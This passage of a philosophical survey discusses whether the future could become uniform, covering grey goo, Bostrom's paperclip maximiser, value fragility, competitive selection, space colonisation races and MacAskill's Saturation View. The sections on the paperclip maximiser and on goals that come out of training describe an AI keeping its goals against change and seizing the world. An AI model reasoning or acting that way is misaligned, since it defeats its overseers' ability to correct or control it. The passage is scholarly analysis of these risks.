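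Freitas and Merkle also point out, more generally, that humanity has always lived with replicators, from horses and insects to bacteria and viruses, and depends on some of them for food. They see every reason to expect this success to continue. The record is encouraging about replicators that evolved alongside other life and have predators, parasites and particular diets. It is much weaker evidence about a machine with none of these, which is what Drexler had in mind. It also doesn't apply equally to every new organism. Freitas himself mentions "green goo", a limited biological version of the threat in which a disruption to the environment triggers dangerous mutations in living things. Smalley's objection doesn't rule this out, since nobody doubts that the chemistry of a bacterium works.

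## The claim that AI or competition would fill the future with copies

Grey goo copies itself because somebody designed it to. In two other arguments, the future becomes uniform even though nobody designed anything to copy itself. In the first, a powerful AI has a badly chosen goal, and the best way to satisfy it is to make as many copies of one thing as possible. In the second, many agents compete, and whatever doesn't help them compete gradually disappears, though nobody chooses this outcome.

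### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

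The example assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a silly goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The example also assumes that the machine will keep its goal. Bostrom argues that it will, because an agent judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has now. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would make fewer of them if it dropped that goal, so it will avoid dropping it. He restricts the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, may not have.

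Bostrom's 2003 paper also mentions a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, describes several near misses of this kind. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't get bored, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience.

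A second mind in the essay wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it always feels as if it is making discoveries but never makes one. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. The third mind's universe could be full of different things, with a high effective number of types, but he considers it just as empty as the others. So he thinks repetition is only one of the ways value can vanish. He doesn't object to strangeness either, and if things go right, he expects to see a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and life stories no human could understand.

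### Where the sameness comes from

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide among three types of thing, and values them at 1, 0.9 and 0.8 per unit. If value is proportional to quantity, the agent should put all 100 units into the first type, even though the second is nearly as good, because each unit moved to the second would reduce the total value by 0.1.

Now suppose that each further unit of a type adds less than the one before, so that the total value is

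$$V = \sqrt{x_1} + 0.9\sqrt{x_2} + 0.8\sqrt{x_3}.$$

In the best division, the last unit spent on each type adds the same value. The quantities are then proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 : 0.81 : 0.64, or about 41, 33 and 26 units. The effective number of types at order 2 rises from 1 to 2.9.

In some intermediate cases, the value of $x$ units grows as $x^a$, and the best quantities are then proportional to the weights raised to the power $1/(1-a)$.

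| Value of $x$ units grows as | Best division of 100 units | Effective types ($D_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 100, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| $x^{0.99}$ | 99.997, 0.003, 0.000 | 1.00 |
| $x^{0.9}$ | 69, 24, 7 | 1.87 |
| $x^{0.5}$ | 41, 33, 26 | 2.91 |

Diminishing returns therefore produce variety only if returns fall fast enough to outweigh the differences between the types.

Intelligence appears nowhere in this calculation. A cleverer agent might gather more resources or discover a better type to put first, but the shape of the goal would still determine how it divided them. Intelligence does matter in one way, since a clumsy agent with a linear goal might spread its resources by mistake and a clever one would not. Good intentions don't change the result either. Someone who simply adds up happiness, and who has found the happiest possible life, is in the top row of the table. (Whether further copies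 of a life really add less value is a question for ethics, which the arithmetic can't answer.)

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that an intelligent agent must try new methods to find out which is best, but can do so without anything like human boredom. A paperclip maximiser would put some of its resources into looking for better methods and the rest into using the best one found so far. With 10^50 paperclips still to make, a method that is 1% more efficient is worth 10^48 of them, so the early search would be very thorough. As improvements became harder to find, the machine would do less research and more repetition. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. One commenter doubted that this is true of people in general, because plenty of them seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year.

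Because of all this preparation, the paperclip universe would take a very long time to become uniform. The machine would need mines, power stations, spacecraft and laboratories, and Yudkowsky notes that it might make no paperclips until after a long phase of harvesting. During that phase, it would run a varied and intricate industrial civilisation. If rivals or changing conditions kept creating new problems for the machine, the phase could last much longer. But the machine doesn't value this industry in itself, so once a factory had no more work to do, its best use would be as raw material for paperclips.

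### How much a near miss costs

The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned the fragility claim in her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She was not convinced that even a small gap between a description of what is good and what is truly good would mean losing everything.

The example of the three types partly supports her. If the square-root formula correctly describes what is good, an AI that gets the weights backwards, valuing the third type most and the first least, still achieves 98% of the possible value, and an AI that leaves out the third type achieves 86%. But if the goods multiply instead of adding up, leaving one out reduces the total value to zero.

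Yudkowsky writes that value has more than one dimension whose loss would make the future worthless. This is true only if those dimensions multiply together, so that losing one reduces the total to zero. Consciousness plausibly works this way, since without it nobody could enjoy anything else. It is much less clear that novelty does. A mind without boredom that kept repeating one excellent experience would still enjoy it, and someone who judges futures by total happiness would consider that future very good.

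A very strict version of the fragility claim implies that a future optimised for one person's values would be nearly worthless by her neighbour's, because people also differ in what they value. Some may accept this conclusion, but it would mean that the problem isn't limited to machines.

Grace also considers how an AI would gain so much influence. If it took over the world abruptly, any error in its goals at that moment could be permanent. If it gradually became a large part of the world's systems while people could still modify or replace it, the outcome would depend on whether they corrected its errors faster than its influence grew. A goal that would be disastrous if it were never changed might do little harm if people revised it every few months.

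Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, suggested in a 2018 essay that an AI that did not share human preferences might still be a good successor to humanity, if it flourished on its own terms and people had reason to be glad for it. Yudkowsky agrees that such a future could be wonderful, but he objects that it won't happen unless something that wants it makes it happen, and he thinks the relevant wants exist only in human brains. They disagree partly about how often other processes would produce minds that care about variety and experience. Evolution on Earth has produced at least one species that does, but that is too small a sample to settle the question.

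### Goals that come out of training

In Bostrom's story, programmers give a machine its goal. Developers of today's leading systems adjust billions of numbers until a network predicts text well, then train it further on many tasks, without writing a goal into it. The training process has a score to maximise, but maximising that score need not be the trained system's goal.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the danger for modern AIs in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that the systems end up with preferences nobody intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar was a source of energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence developed this way would probably want a jumble of odd things rather than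 one simple quantity.

With enough resources, an agent with a jumble of goals may produce little more variety than an agent with one. Suppose an agent values $x$ units of art at $10\sqrt{x}$ and $y$ units of paperclips at $y$. It makes art until another unit of art is worth less than another unit of paperclips, which happens at 25 units. With 100 units of resources, a quarter goes to art and the effective number of types is 1.6. With a million units, the agent still makes only 25 units of art, or 0.0025% of the total. Once resources are large enough, almost all of them go to the good whose returns diminish most slowly. But the agent doesn't cut back on those 25 units of art as its paperclip production grows. Similarly, an AI that cared a little about humanity might keep us in something like a nature reserve while filling the surrounding galaxies with something else.

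These examples all describe an agent that maximises something over all the resources it can get. A system trained to complete tasks might instead stop when each task was done, or follow a mixture of habits that doesn't amount to maximising anything. Such a system would not fill the universe with copies, even if its goals were poor. Training on longer and more open-ended work might strengthen those habits or replace them with something closer to maximising, and the paperclip argument alone doesn't show which would happen. The measured similarity of today's models' writing doesn't show this either, because a model can produce similar essays without having a uniform world as its goal.

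### Competition with nobody in charge

The second route is competition, which requires neither superintelligence nor a mistaken goal. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) illustrates it with rats that arrive on an island full of food. At first they have time to compose great works of art. Then their population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed. Some rats abandon art to spend more time looking for food, and in each generation they die at a slightly lower rate than the rest, until no rat composes anything.

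Alexander calls situations like this multipolar traps. The competition rewards one thing, and some competitors find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. The others must do the same or lose, so eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

A small advantage is enough, given time. If the artless rats start as one in a million and multiply 1% faster per generation, they will equal the artists in number after about 1,390 generations. That would take rats several centuries, but software that copied itself once a day would take less than four years.

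The arithmetic is similar to that of the linear goal. If each type's growth rate stays fixed, the fastest-growing type ends up with nearly everything, even if it grows only slightly faster than the rest. But several types can coexist if each grows more slowly as it becomes common, and competition sometimes opens up new niches, so competition need not produce uniformity.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how selection might change minds if people could become "uploads", minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of the brain. Competitive uploads start paying specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally to manage their lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out over time to more efficient rivals. The result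 could be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose everything that makes their lives worth living. Evolution once favoured creatures that enjoy play, friendship and music. In future it might favour non-stop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Neither scenario has to be a world of copies. Bostrom explicitly sets aside cases in which evolution erodes complexity, and his mindless economy may contain structures more intricate than anything that exists today. In the first scenario, the common standards create some pressure towards sameness, but he allows for several standards and for modules that translate between them. Experience or enjoyment disappears instead. This is a problem for measuring the catastrophe by complexity or diversity, because both could rise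 while everything people care about was being lost.

The scenarios depend on severe competition. Most people today can afford some leisure because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could double within days. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, and exponential population growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything unprofitable.

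Traits that look useless have survived harsh competition before. A peacock's tail takes so much energy to grow that it is a reliable sign of health, and music and humour may have helped humans as similar signals. Bostrom doubts that signalling would preserve music and humour among uploads. Much display in nature is connected with sexual selection, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. They might also prove their qualities by hiring an auditor to inspect their minds directly, which would take less effort than a display such as learning the violin. And some displays are not worth preserving, such as ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroy their own wealth.

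### Racing for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applies the same reasoning to space. He models a wave of settlers moving between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets the oasis. Early colonists may have all sorts of values, but after enough generations the colonists at the front will be descendants of those who moved fastest.

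Let $x$ be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, $T$ the time between them, and $G$ the expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. At the leading edge, settlers behave as if they were solving

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1.$$

If a colony could expect more than one surviving seed, its descendants could give up some of that surplus to go faster, and they would pull ahead. The front therefore settles into a state where each colony launches a great many seeds and on average only one succeeds. This gives tough seeds a large advantage. If one ordinary seed in a trillion gets through, a seed twice as penetrating gets through one time in a million.

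Hanson also finds that all seeds launched from the same region at the same time have the same speed and hardness, and aim for the same destination region. But he partly assumes this uniformity, since he derives the result for colonists who already share the same preferences and technology, on the grounds that selection has had a long time to work.

In Hanson's model, however, the race leaves a narrow front of very similar colonists and a huge, mostly quiet region behind it, rather than a universe full of copies. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers use whatever supports rapid growth and then move on, and few remain far behind the front. He suggests this might explain why astronomers see so many unused resources. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that less than 1% of each star's light was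 being intercepted. Hanson acknowledges that slower settlers with different values might later use the region behind the front.

In a mailing-list discussion of these ideas with Hanson in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for very long, but said one would have to work out a model to see.

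Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so selection has many generations to work on. Long-range colonisation would involve few generations. Suppose ships travel at half the speed of light, and some settlers pause for 20 years at each stop to build something they care about. If stops are 10 light years apart, each journey takes 20 years and the pause halves their average speed. If stops are 1,000 light years apart, the pause slows them by only 1%. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations in the first case and 100 in the second.

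Settlers who wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing and varied lives could also postpone the pause, behaving exactly like the racers until every star had an owner and only then starting to build. Selection at the front would favor neither group, since it acts on what they do there and not on their plans for afterwards. This strategy fails if the settlers' values change during the race, which is a serious risk over 10,000 generations and a smaller one over 100.

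### Checks on competition

Alexander says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination, among other things, have limited multipolar traps so far, but he argues that technological change will weaken these checks. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, finds him too pessimistic about human nature. It suggests that niceness can win if people are just 95% selfish, rather than the 100% he seems to assume. A little generosity can support a lot of cooperation if people reward it in one another. But if generous agents leave fewer copies of themselves than selfish ones, selection will gradually remove that 5% of generosity too.

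Imperfect inheritance slows selection among humans. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community in which the average woman has nine children. If seven of every nine children left when they grew up, the community would not grow at all, however strongly it favoured large families. Digital minds, the population Bostrom is worried about, could check each copy against the original and eliminate nearly all errors, so competition would act on them much more reliably.

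*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied present-day language models competing for audiences in settings such as advertising, election campaigns and social media, and reported that misalignment emerged. The paper is about competition eroding a value people hold, the mechanism Alexander describes, and not about models becoming identical.

The remaining possibility is coordination. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of behaviour among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom goes further and argues that if the default course of evolution is bad, only a "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) could change it. A smaller power could tax mindless outsourcing and subsidise worthwhile lives, but it would become less productive than its neighbours, and selection would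 resume between powers.

Bostrom considers preventing harmful types from arising, but rejects this as a complete solution because it might require banning individual experimentation and all social change. That would produce a "fossilized world" that was also uniform. A singleton could be more permissive, perhaps as a democratic world government that allows many ways of life and intervenes only when one threatens the rest. He admits that creating a singleton could also raise the risk of permanent global oppression.

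A singleton's goals would matter greatly because no rival could correct them. Bostrom says a singleton could be a superintelligent machine, and one whose only goal was to make paperclips would end competition as effectively as a benevolent one.

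## The view that a uniform future is a loss in itself

A benevolent singleton that cared only about total happiness might also fill the universe with copies of the happiest life it could find. Nobody in that future would be unhappy, but some philosophers think it would still be a great loss, because variety has value apart from what it does for anyone.

### Variety and Homogeneity

The philosopher William MacAskill develops this view in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 Forethought draft of his ongoing work with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone leads a very good life, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Almost everyone differs greatly from everyone else in body, personality, interests and accomplishments. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character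 and life history.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better. In Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View*, he compares a future with only one kind of life to a song with only one note. Yet most theories that rank populations favour Homogeneity, which has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality. Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up the Pareto principle, that making some people better off and nobody worse off is always an improvement.

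Societies have not yet faced a clear choice between diversity and welfare, because institutions that enforced uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds, if they are possible, could create that choice. A civilisation could search for the mind design that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then run enormous numbers of perfect copies. Someone who simply added up welfare would put all resources into that design. Critics call this "tiling the universe with hedonium", hedonium being matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

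### Four arguments for variety

In his first argument, MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a moment of love or creative insight so wonderful that they would give up years of ordinary happy life to have it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the future consists of that moment, relived almost without end, and nobody ever experiences the first. To MacAskill, this feels like a tremendous loss.

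Many people will share the feeling that a uniform future is a loss, but that feeling may not justify much diversity. Suppose the future has room for 10^50 moments, and filling it with the best moment would leave out another that is one part in a billion less happy. Including the missing moment once would lose almost no happiness. Giving it half of the future would lose as much happiness as 5×10^40 of the best moments contain. Someone can feel strongly that the missing moment should happen at least once without thinking that an even split is worth that loss.

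The second argument concerns variety within a life. If you could live for an extremely long time, you would probably choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if you were guaranteed never to get bored. MacAskill extends this to whole populations by asking, as the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare did, which outcome you would choose if you had to live every life in it. If you chose Homogeneity, you would live the same life billions of times.

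However, nobody in Homogeneity repeats anything, since each copy lives only once. The argument works only if separate people are something like stages of a single life. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts this and suggests that, from a moral point of view, everyone may share a single life, though he does not want to rely much on the metaphysics. But people also want some things in their lives to stay the same. Most would rather spend fifty years with one spouse than a year with each of fifty. If wishes about a single life carry over to populations, this one should too, and it would favour some kinds of uniformity.

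MacAskill's third argument draws on art and achievement. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica, and each further replica seems to add less. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If such things have special value because they have been realised at all, the same may be true of lives and experiences. On this view, even people who think that only welfare matters could say the original *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

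The polar example depends on the date, because the first expedition did what nobody had done before. MacAskill's theory gives no weight to dates. Value in the theory depends on everything that exists at any time, so if a life has a million copies, the last contributes exactly as much as the first. These examples can therefore support the theory where they concern rarity, but not where they concern being first.

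The last argument is that a theory on which variety has value also avoids several notorious problems in population ethics. This is more a reason to adopt the theory than a reason to value variety. Someone who does not care about variety might accept the theory for its other benefits if its drawbacks were small enough.

### How the Saturation View works

The theory begins with a space of types, which are qualitative kinds of life or experience. An experience's type might include whether it feels joyful or calm, how complex it is, and what it is about. The more similar two types are, the closer they lie in the space. Welfare is not part of the type, so two experiences can be of the same type even if one is better than the other.

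MacAskill pictures the space as a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp over its point and to the lamps nearby. The brighter a lamp is, the less extra current brightens it, and no lamp can quite reach its maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total light on the wheel.

In the mathematical version, a world is a list of experiences, each with a type $t_i$ and a welfare level $u_i$. The positive intensity at a point $s$ is

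$$I^+(s) = \sum_{u_i > 0} u_i\,\sigma(t_i, s),$$

where $\sigma$ equals 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a limited distance. A function $\varphi$ then turns intensity into illumination. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly, and approaches 1 without exceeding it. Suffering has a separate intensity, $I^-$, and the value of the world is

$$V = \int C(s)\,\varphi(I^+(s))\,d\mu(s) - \int C(s)\,\varphi(I^-(s))\,d\mu(s).$$

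Here $\mu$ measures the size of regions of the space, and $C(s)$ is the value available at $s$ when it is fully lit. The total of $C$ over the whole space is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

Intensity resembles what Leinster calls ordinariness, because both add up everything in the neighbourhood, weighted by similarity. But intensity depends on amounts rather than proportions. As a galaxy fills with copies of one contented village, the effective number of types falls almost to 1. On the Saturation View, each new village still makes the galaxy better, because adding good lives never reduces value, and the only loss is that the inhabitants have done much less well than they could have.

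The first copies also count for nearly as much as the original, because MacAskill's preferred $\varphi$ is close to a straight line at low intensities. In his follow-up, MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that two perfectly blissful minds with identical experiences are one mind, so the second adds nothing. On that idea, changing the shade of a background object would make the second mind count in full, and the best future would be a vast number of lives that differed only in trivial details. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a slightly altered copy both start out worth almost as much as the original, and both add less as their part of the space fills up. Adding serial numbers to paperclips would also make no difference on the Saturation View.

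How bad a uniform future would be depends mostly on how much of the possible value a single type of life or experience can achieve. MacAskill thinks one type can achieve only a tiny fraction, so coming close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of different types. Suppose the space of possible lives and experiences had 10^24 equally valuable regions, and each type could achieve the value of only one. A universe of one endlessly repeated experience could then never achieve more than 10^-24 of the possible value, which would be a drastic loss of potential.

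But nearly every other future would be a drastic loss too. MacAskill accepts that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all the lives were human-inspired, with no alien or artificial forms. Anyone who thinks such a future would be close to ideal has reason to doubt that the reach of each type is so small.

He also describes how people could end up in a uniform future without wanting one. If everyone tries to make their own life as good as possible, they may all settle on the same best life. Each choice makes sense by itself, but together the choices eliminate most of the variety. People who valued variety might all prefer an agreement under which different groups lived in very different ways.

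The theory can be applied to whole lives or to experiences. MacAskill leans towards experiences, partly because a theory about whole lives would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even if the second group were worse off. Applying the theory to experiences changes what is wrong with Homogeneity. A universe of copies of one long and eventful life would contain a great many types of experience, so it would be much better than a universe in which one moment repeats for ever. On this theory, complexity has no value in itself, but a complex life can add value through the variety of experience it contains.

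### A model with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a grid of three cells by three. The eight outer cells are types whose lives have welfare of at least 0.01, or −0.01 and below if they are bad. The central cell is for lives closer to zero. Each outer life divides its welfare equally between its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A life in a corner therefore reaches four cells and a life on an edge reaches six, while a life in the centre lights only the centre. The function from intensity to illumination is

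$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}.$$

His sample population has two red lives with welfare 3 and 5, a purple life with welfare 6, and a turquoise life with welfare −4. Red and turquoise are corner cells, and purple is an edge cell next to red. The red lives have a combined welfare of 8, so they send 2 units to each of four cells. The purple life sends 1 unit to each of six cells, including those four.

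| Cells | From red | From purple | Intensity | Illumination per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells reached by both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 cells reached only by purple | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 remaining cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive light totals 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The turquoise life sends 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, for a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

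In Homogeneity, all the lives belong to one type, so they light at most six cells. Each cell is worth less than 1 however bright it gets, so the world's value stays below 6, or below 4 if the type is in a corner. In Variety, the lives belong to all eight outer types and light all nine cells, so the value can approach 9. The next table compares the values when the same total welfare goes either to one edge type or equally to the eight outer types.

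| Total welfare | One edge type | Eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Variety hardly matters in the smallest population, where Homogeneity would be the better world if its copies had just 3% more welfare. Once total welfare reaches 20, the varied world is better than any possible world of one type, however many copies it contains. In a realistic version of the theory, this would still happen, but only at astronomical numbers. Someone who thinks that each happy life adds the same amount of value, whoever else exists, will reject the theory for this reason.

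### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. A billion people with welfare of 100 each have less total welfare than 10^15 people with welfare of 0.001 each, so the second population is better, even though its lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general result that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better, larger population of lives barely worth living, which he pictured as lives of Muzak and potatoes.

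Even without the total view, two steps that seem harmless lead to the conclusion that a world of barely good lives can be better than a world of excellent ones. The first step makes everyone in the world of excellent lives slightly better off and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely good, which surely doesn't make things worse. The second shares out welfare equally, at a level slightly above the new average, which seems to be an improvement. Everyone now has a barely good life, yet the world is supposedly better than the original.

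In the nine-cell model, MacAskill starts with 10^49 lives of each outer type, all with welfare of 10. This world is worth very nearly 9. Adding 10^100 lives with welfare of 0.001 puts another 10^97 units of welfare into the central cell and makes the world very slightly better, so the first step succeeds. The second step fails because equalising everyone's welfare would reduce the world's value from nearly 9 to less than 1. Barely good lives belong in the central cell, which can never be worth more than 1. MacAskill accepts that equalising is an improvement only when everyone keeps the type of life they had, which is impossible here.

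The result depends on an assumption he calls low-welfare confinement, which says that the best possible world of barely good lives is worth less than the best possible world of better lives. The model satisfies it by giving barely good lives only one cell out of nine. But the assumption only prevents barely good lives from outweighing worlds that are good enough. For example, in the model a single excellent life of an edge type, with a welfare of 1, is worth about 0.86, while ten million lives at 0.001 are worth more than 0.99.

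MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. First, he treats the map of types as a moral map, on which only variety worth having should count. He thinks that people who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant have already judged that no amount of dreary variety makes up for the lack of the best experiences. Second, he argues that barely good experiences really are less varied. Creative insight and the sense of the sublime do not seem to come in faint versions, and he sees no reason to think that many types of experience exist only in faint form.

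The first defence makes the theory consistent with rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is not a reason to reject that conclusion, because MacAskill drew the map partly with that result in mind. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the whole map on similar grounds, because MacAskill and his collaborators fitted it to their own moral intuitions. Paolo Lammens, a commenter on MacAskill's post announcing the draft, thought it equally plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones.

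The second defence offers independent support, but it works only for experiences, not for whole lives. A life can contain ecstasy and agony that almost cancel out, and a population of such "rollercoaster" lives could cover the entire map while each life was barely worth living. MacAskill prefers a version of the theory that counts experiences. It implies that a large enough population of these lives can be better than an excellent population, but he does not find this version of the conclusion repugnant.

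The upper limit on value also makes long-shot gambles less attractive. On the total view, a guaranteed utopia is worse than a minuscule chance of a sufficiently larger one. On the Saturation View, a gamble that pays off with probability $p$, and otherwise produces nothing, is worth at most $p$ times the maximum. A guaranteed utopia with half the maximum value is therefore better than any such gamble with less than an even chance of paying off.

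In an infinite universe, total welfare can be infinite or undefined, whereas $V$ is always an ordinary number. A universe with infinitely many copies of one good life improves if a few lives of very different types are added. But if it already contains infinitely many good experiences of every type, $V$ is at its maximum and nothing anyone does can increase it. MacAskill says we may well live in such a universe. He suggests using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that another good life could still increase $V$ by an infinitely small amount.

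### Plenitude

The idea that variety makes the world better is much older than the idea of digital minds. In *The Great Chain of Being*, the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy (1936) traced it from Plato to the Romantics and named it the principle of plenitude. The principle holds that no real possibility of being can remain unfulfilled, and that "the world is the better, the more things it contains".

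Plato argued that a perfectly good maker would be free of envy, and so would not begrudge existence to anything that could have it. Thomas Aquinas argued that no single kind of creature could adequately resemble God, so creation needed many kinds. He wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone. In his view, adding a new species improves the universe more than adding another individual of an existing species.

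Leibniz (1697) holds in *The Ultimate Origin of Things* that every possible thing strains towards existence in proportion to its perfection. Space and time can hold only so much, so the combination that comes to exist is the one with the greatest variety of kinds, like tiles laid to fit as many as possible into a given area. In his *Theodicy*, as Lovejoy quotes him, he says that it would be a kind of poverty to have a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil in your library, and that Midas was less rich when he had only gold.

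The library example is persuasive partly because the library has one owner, who has little use for a second copy of Virgil. But a thousand readers could use a thousand copies, and in Homogeneity a different person enjoys each copy of the good life. Leibniz can reply that God chooses the world as a whole and cares about its perfection as a whole. Someone who doesn't appeal to God needs another way to treat the world as a single thing that variety can enrich, such as MacAskill's suggestion that we are all living one life.

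Plenitude is also much less selective than the Saturation View. MacAskill cites the tradition for the thought that God would want many forms of *worthwhile* life, but its defenders used plenitude to justify nearly everything that exists. In the early eighteenth century, Archbishop William King used it to explain why God made predatory lions and venomous vipers. Lovejoy concludes that, under this principle, how excellent a thing is has no bearing on whether its existence is desirable. On the Saturation View, by contrast, a new type of misery makes the world worse.

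MacAskill mentions this tradition as evidence that his intuition is not just a personal quirk. Lovejoy's history supports him on that, but it also shows that many people have taken the opposite view. Lovejoy writes that from the late sixteenth century to the late eighteenth, the dominant assumption in Europe was that religion, morals and art should follow one simple standard, the same for every rational person. The belief that diversity was itself part of excellence became common only with the Romantics.

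### Organic unity, living diversity and information

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its degree of organic unity, meaning how diverse its material is and how tightly that material is unified. A great painting unifies many different shapes and colours in one composition, and an organism unifies its different organs. If two things are equally unified, the one with more diverse material has more value. On this account, a heap of unrelated objects has little value because nothing unifies it, and a row of paperclips has little because it contains hardly any diversity.

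Nozick therefore values organised structure, with diversity as one of its ingredients. On his account, if the future consists of endless copies of a happy life, each copy may have a high degree of organic unity, but the collection has very little because its members are all the same. Whether such a future is impoverished depends on how much weight the whole should get compared with its parts, which the definition of organic unity alone does not settle.

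Arne Næss, the Norwegian philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement, argued that human and non-human life has value in itself, whatever its usefulness to people. In their 1984 platform for the movement, he and George Sessions added that the richness and diversity of life forms help to realise this value and are also valuable in themselves. They concluded that humans have no right to reduce this richness and diversity except to satisfy vital needs.

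Grey goo would violate this principle on the largest possible scale. The platform gives much weaker grounds for objecting to a civilisation that leaves the Earth alone and fills dead planets with copies of one village, since that would not remove any form of life. Næss's principle mainly protects existing diversity, while on the Saturation View it is also a loss if new variety never comes into being.

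Luciano Floridi's information ethics extends moral concern beyond living things to everything that exists. He regards every entity as an informational object, roughly a coherent structure, with at least a minimal worth that other considerations can override. He calls the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of such objects "entropy" and considers it the basic evil. He uses the term differently from Shannon. Overwriting a digital library with zeros would be a clear case of entropy in Floridi's sense, even though it would reduce the library's Shannon entropy to zero.

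Floridi's concern is therefore closer to complexity than to diversity. On his account, grey goo would be a very great evil because it would destroy so much structure, even if the replicators were themselves intricate. Turning a lifeless asteroid into paperclips would be a much smaller evil. He asks people first not to cause entropy, then to prevent and remove it, and finally to help informational objects flourish. A civilisation that built copies of one happy life out of bare rock would destroy little of value, so Floridi could criticise it mainly for not enriching the world more.

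## The view that uniformity matters only for its effects, or not at all

If variety is valuable in itself, one world can be better than another even though nobody in it is better off. Many people find that hard to accept. They may agree that a uniform future would be dangerous, or dull to look at, but deny that uniformity in itself would make it worse.

### An argument in two steps

The case against variety needs only two principles. The Forethought draft of the Saturation View states both, then tries to avoid them. One is the Pareto principle, and the other is *Anonymity*, under which two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Almost all prominent theories of population ethics satisfy both.

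Suppose a world called Variety contains just three people: a sailor with welfare 10, a violinist with 9 and a mathematician with 8. A second world contains the same people living the same kinds of lives, but all three have welfare 10. By Pareto, the second world is better than Variety, because two people are better off and nobody is worse off. A third world, Homogeneity, contains three copies of the sailor, all with welfare 10. It has the same welfare levels as the second world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

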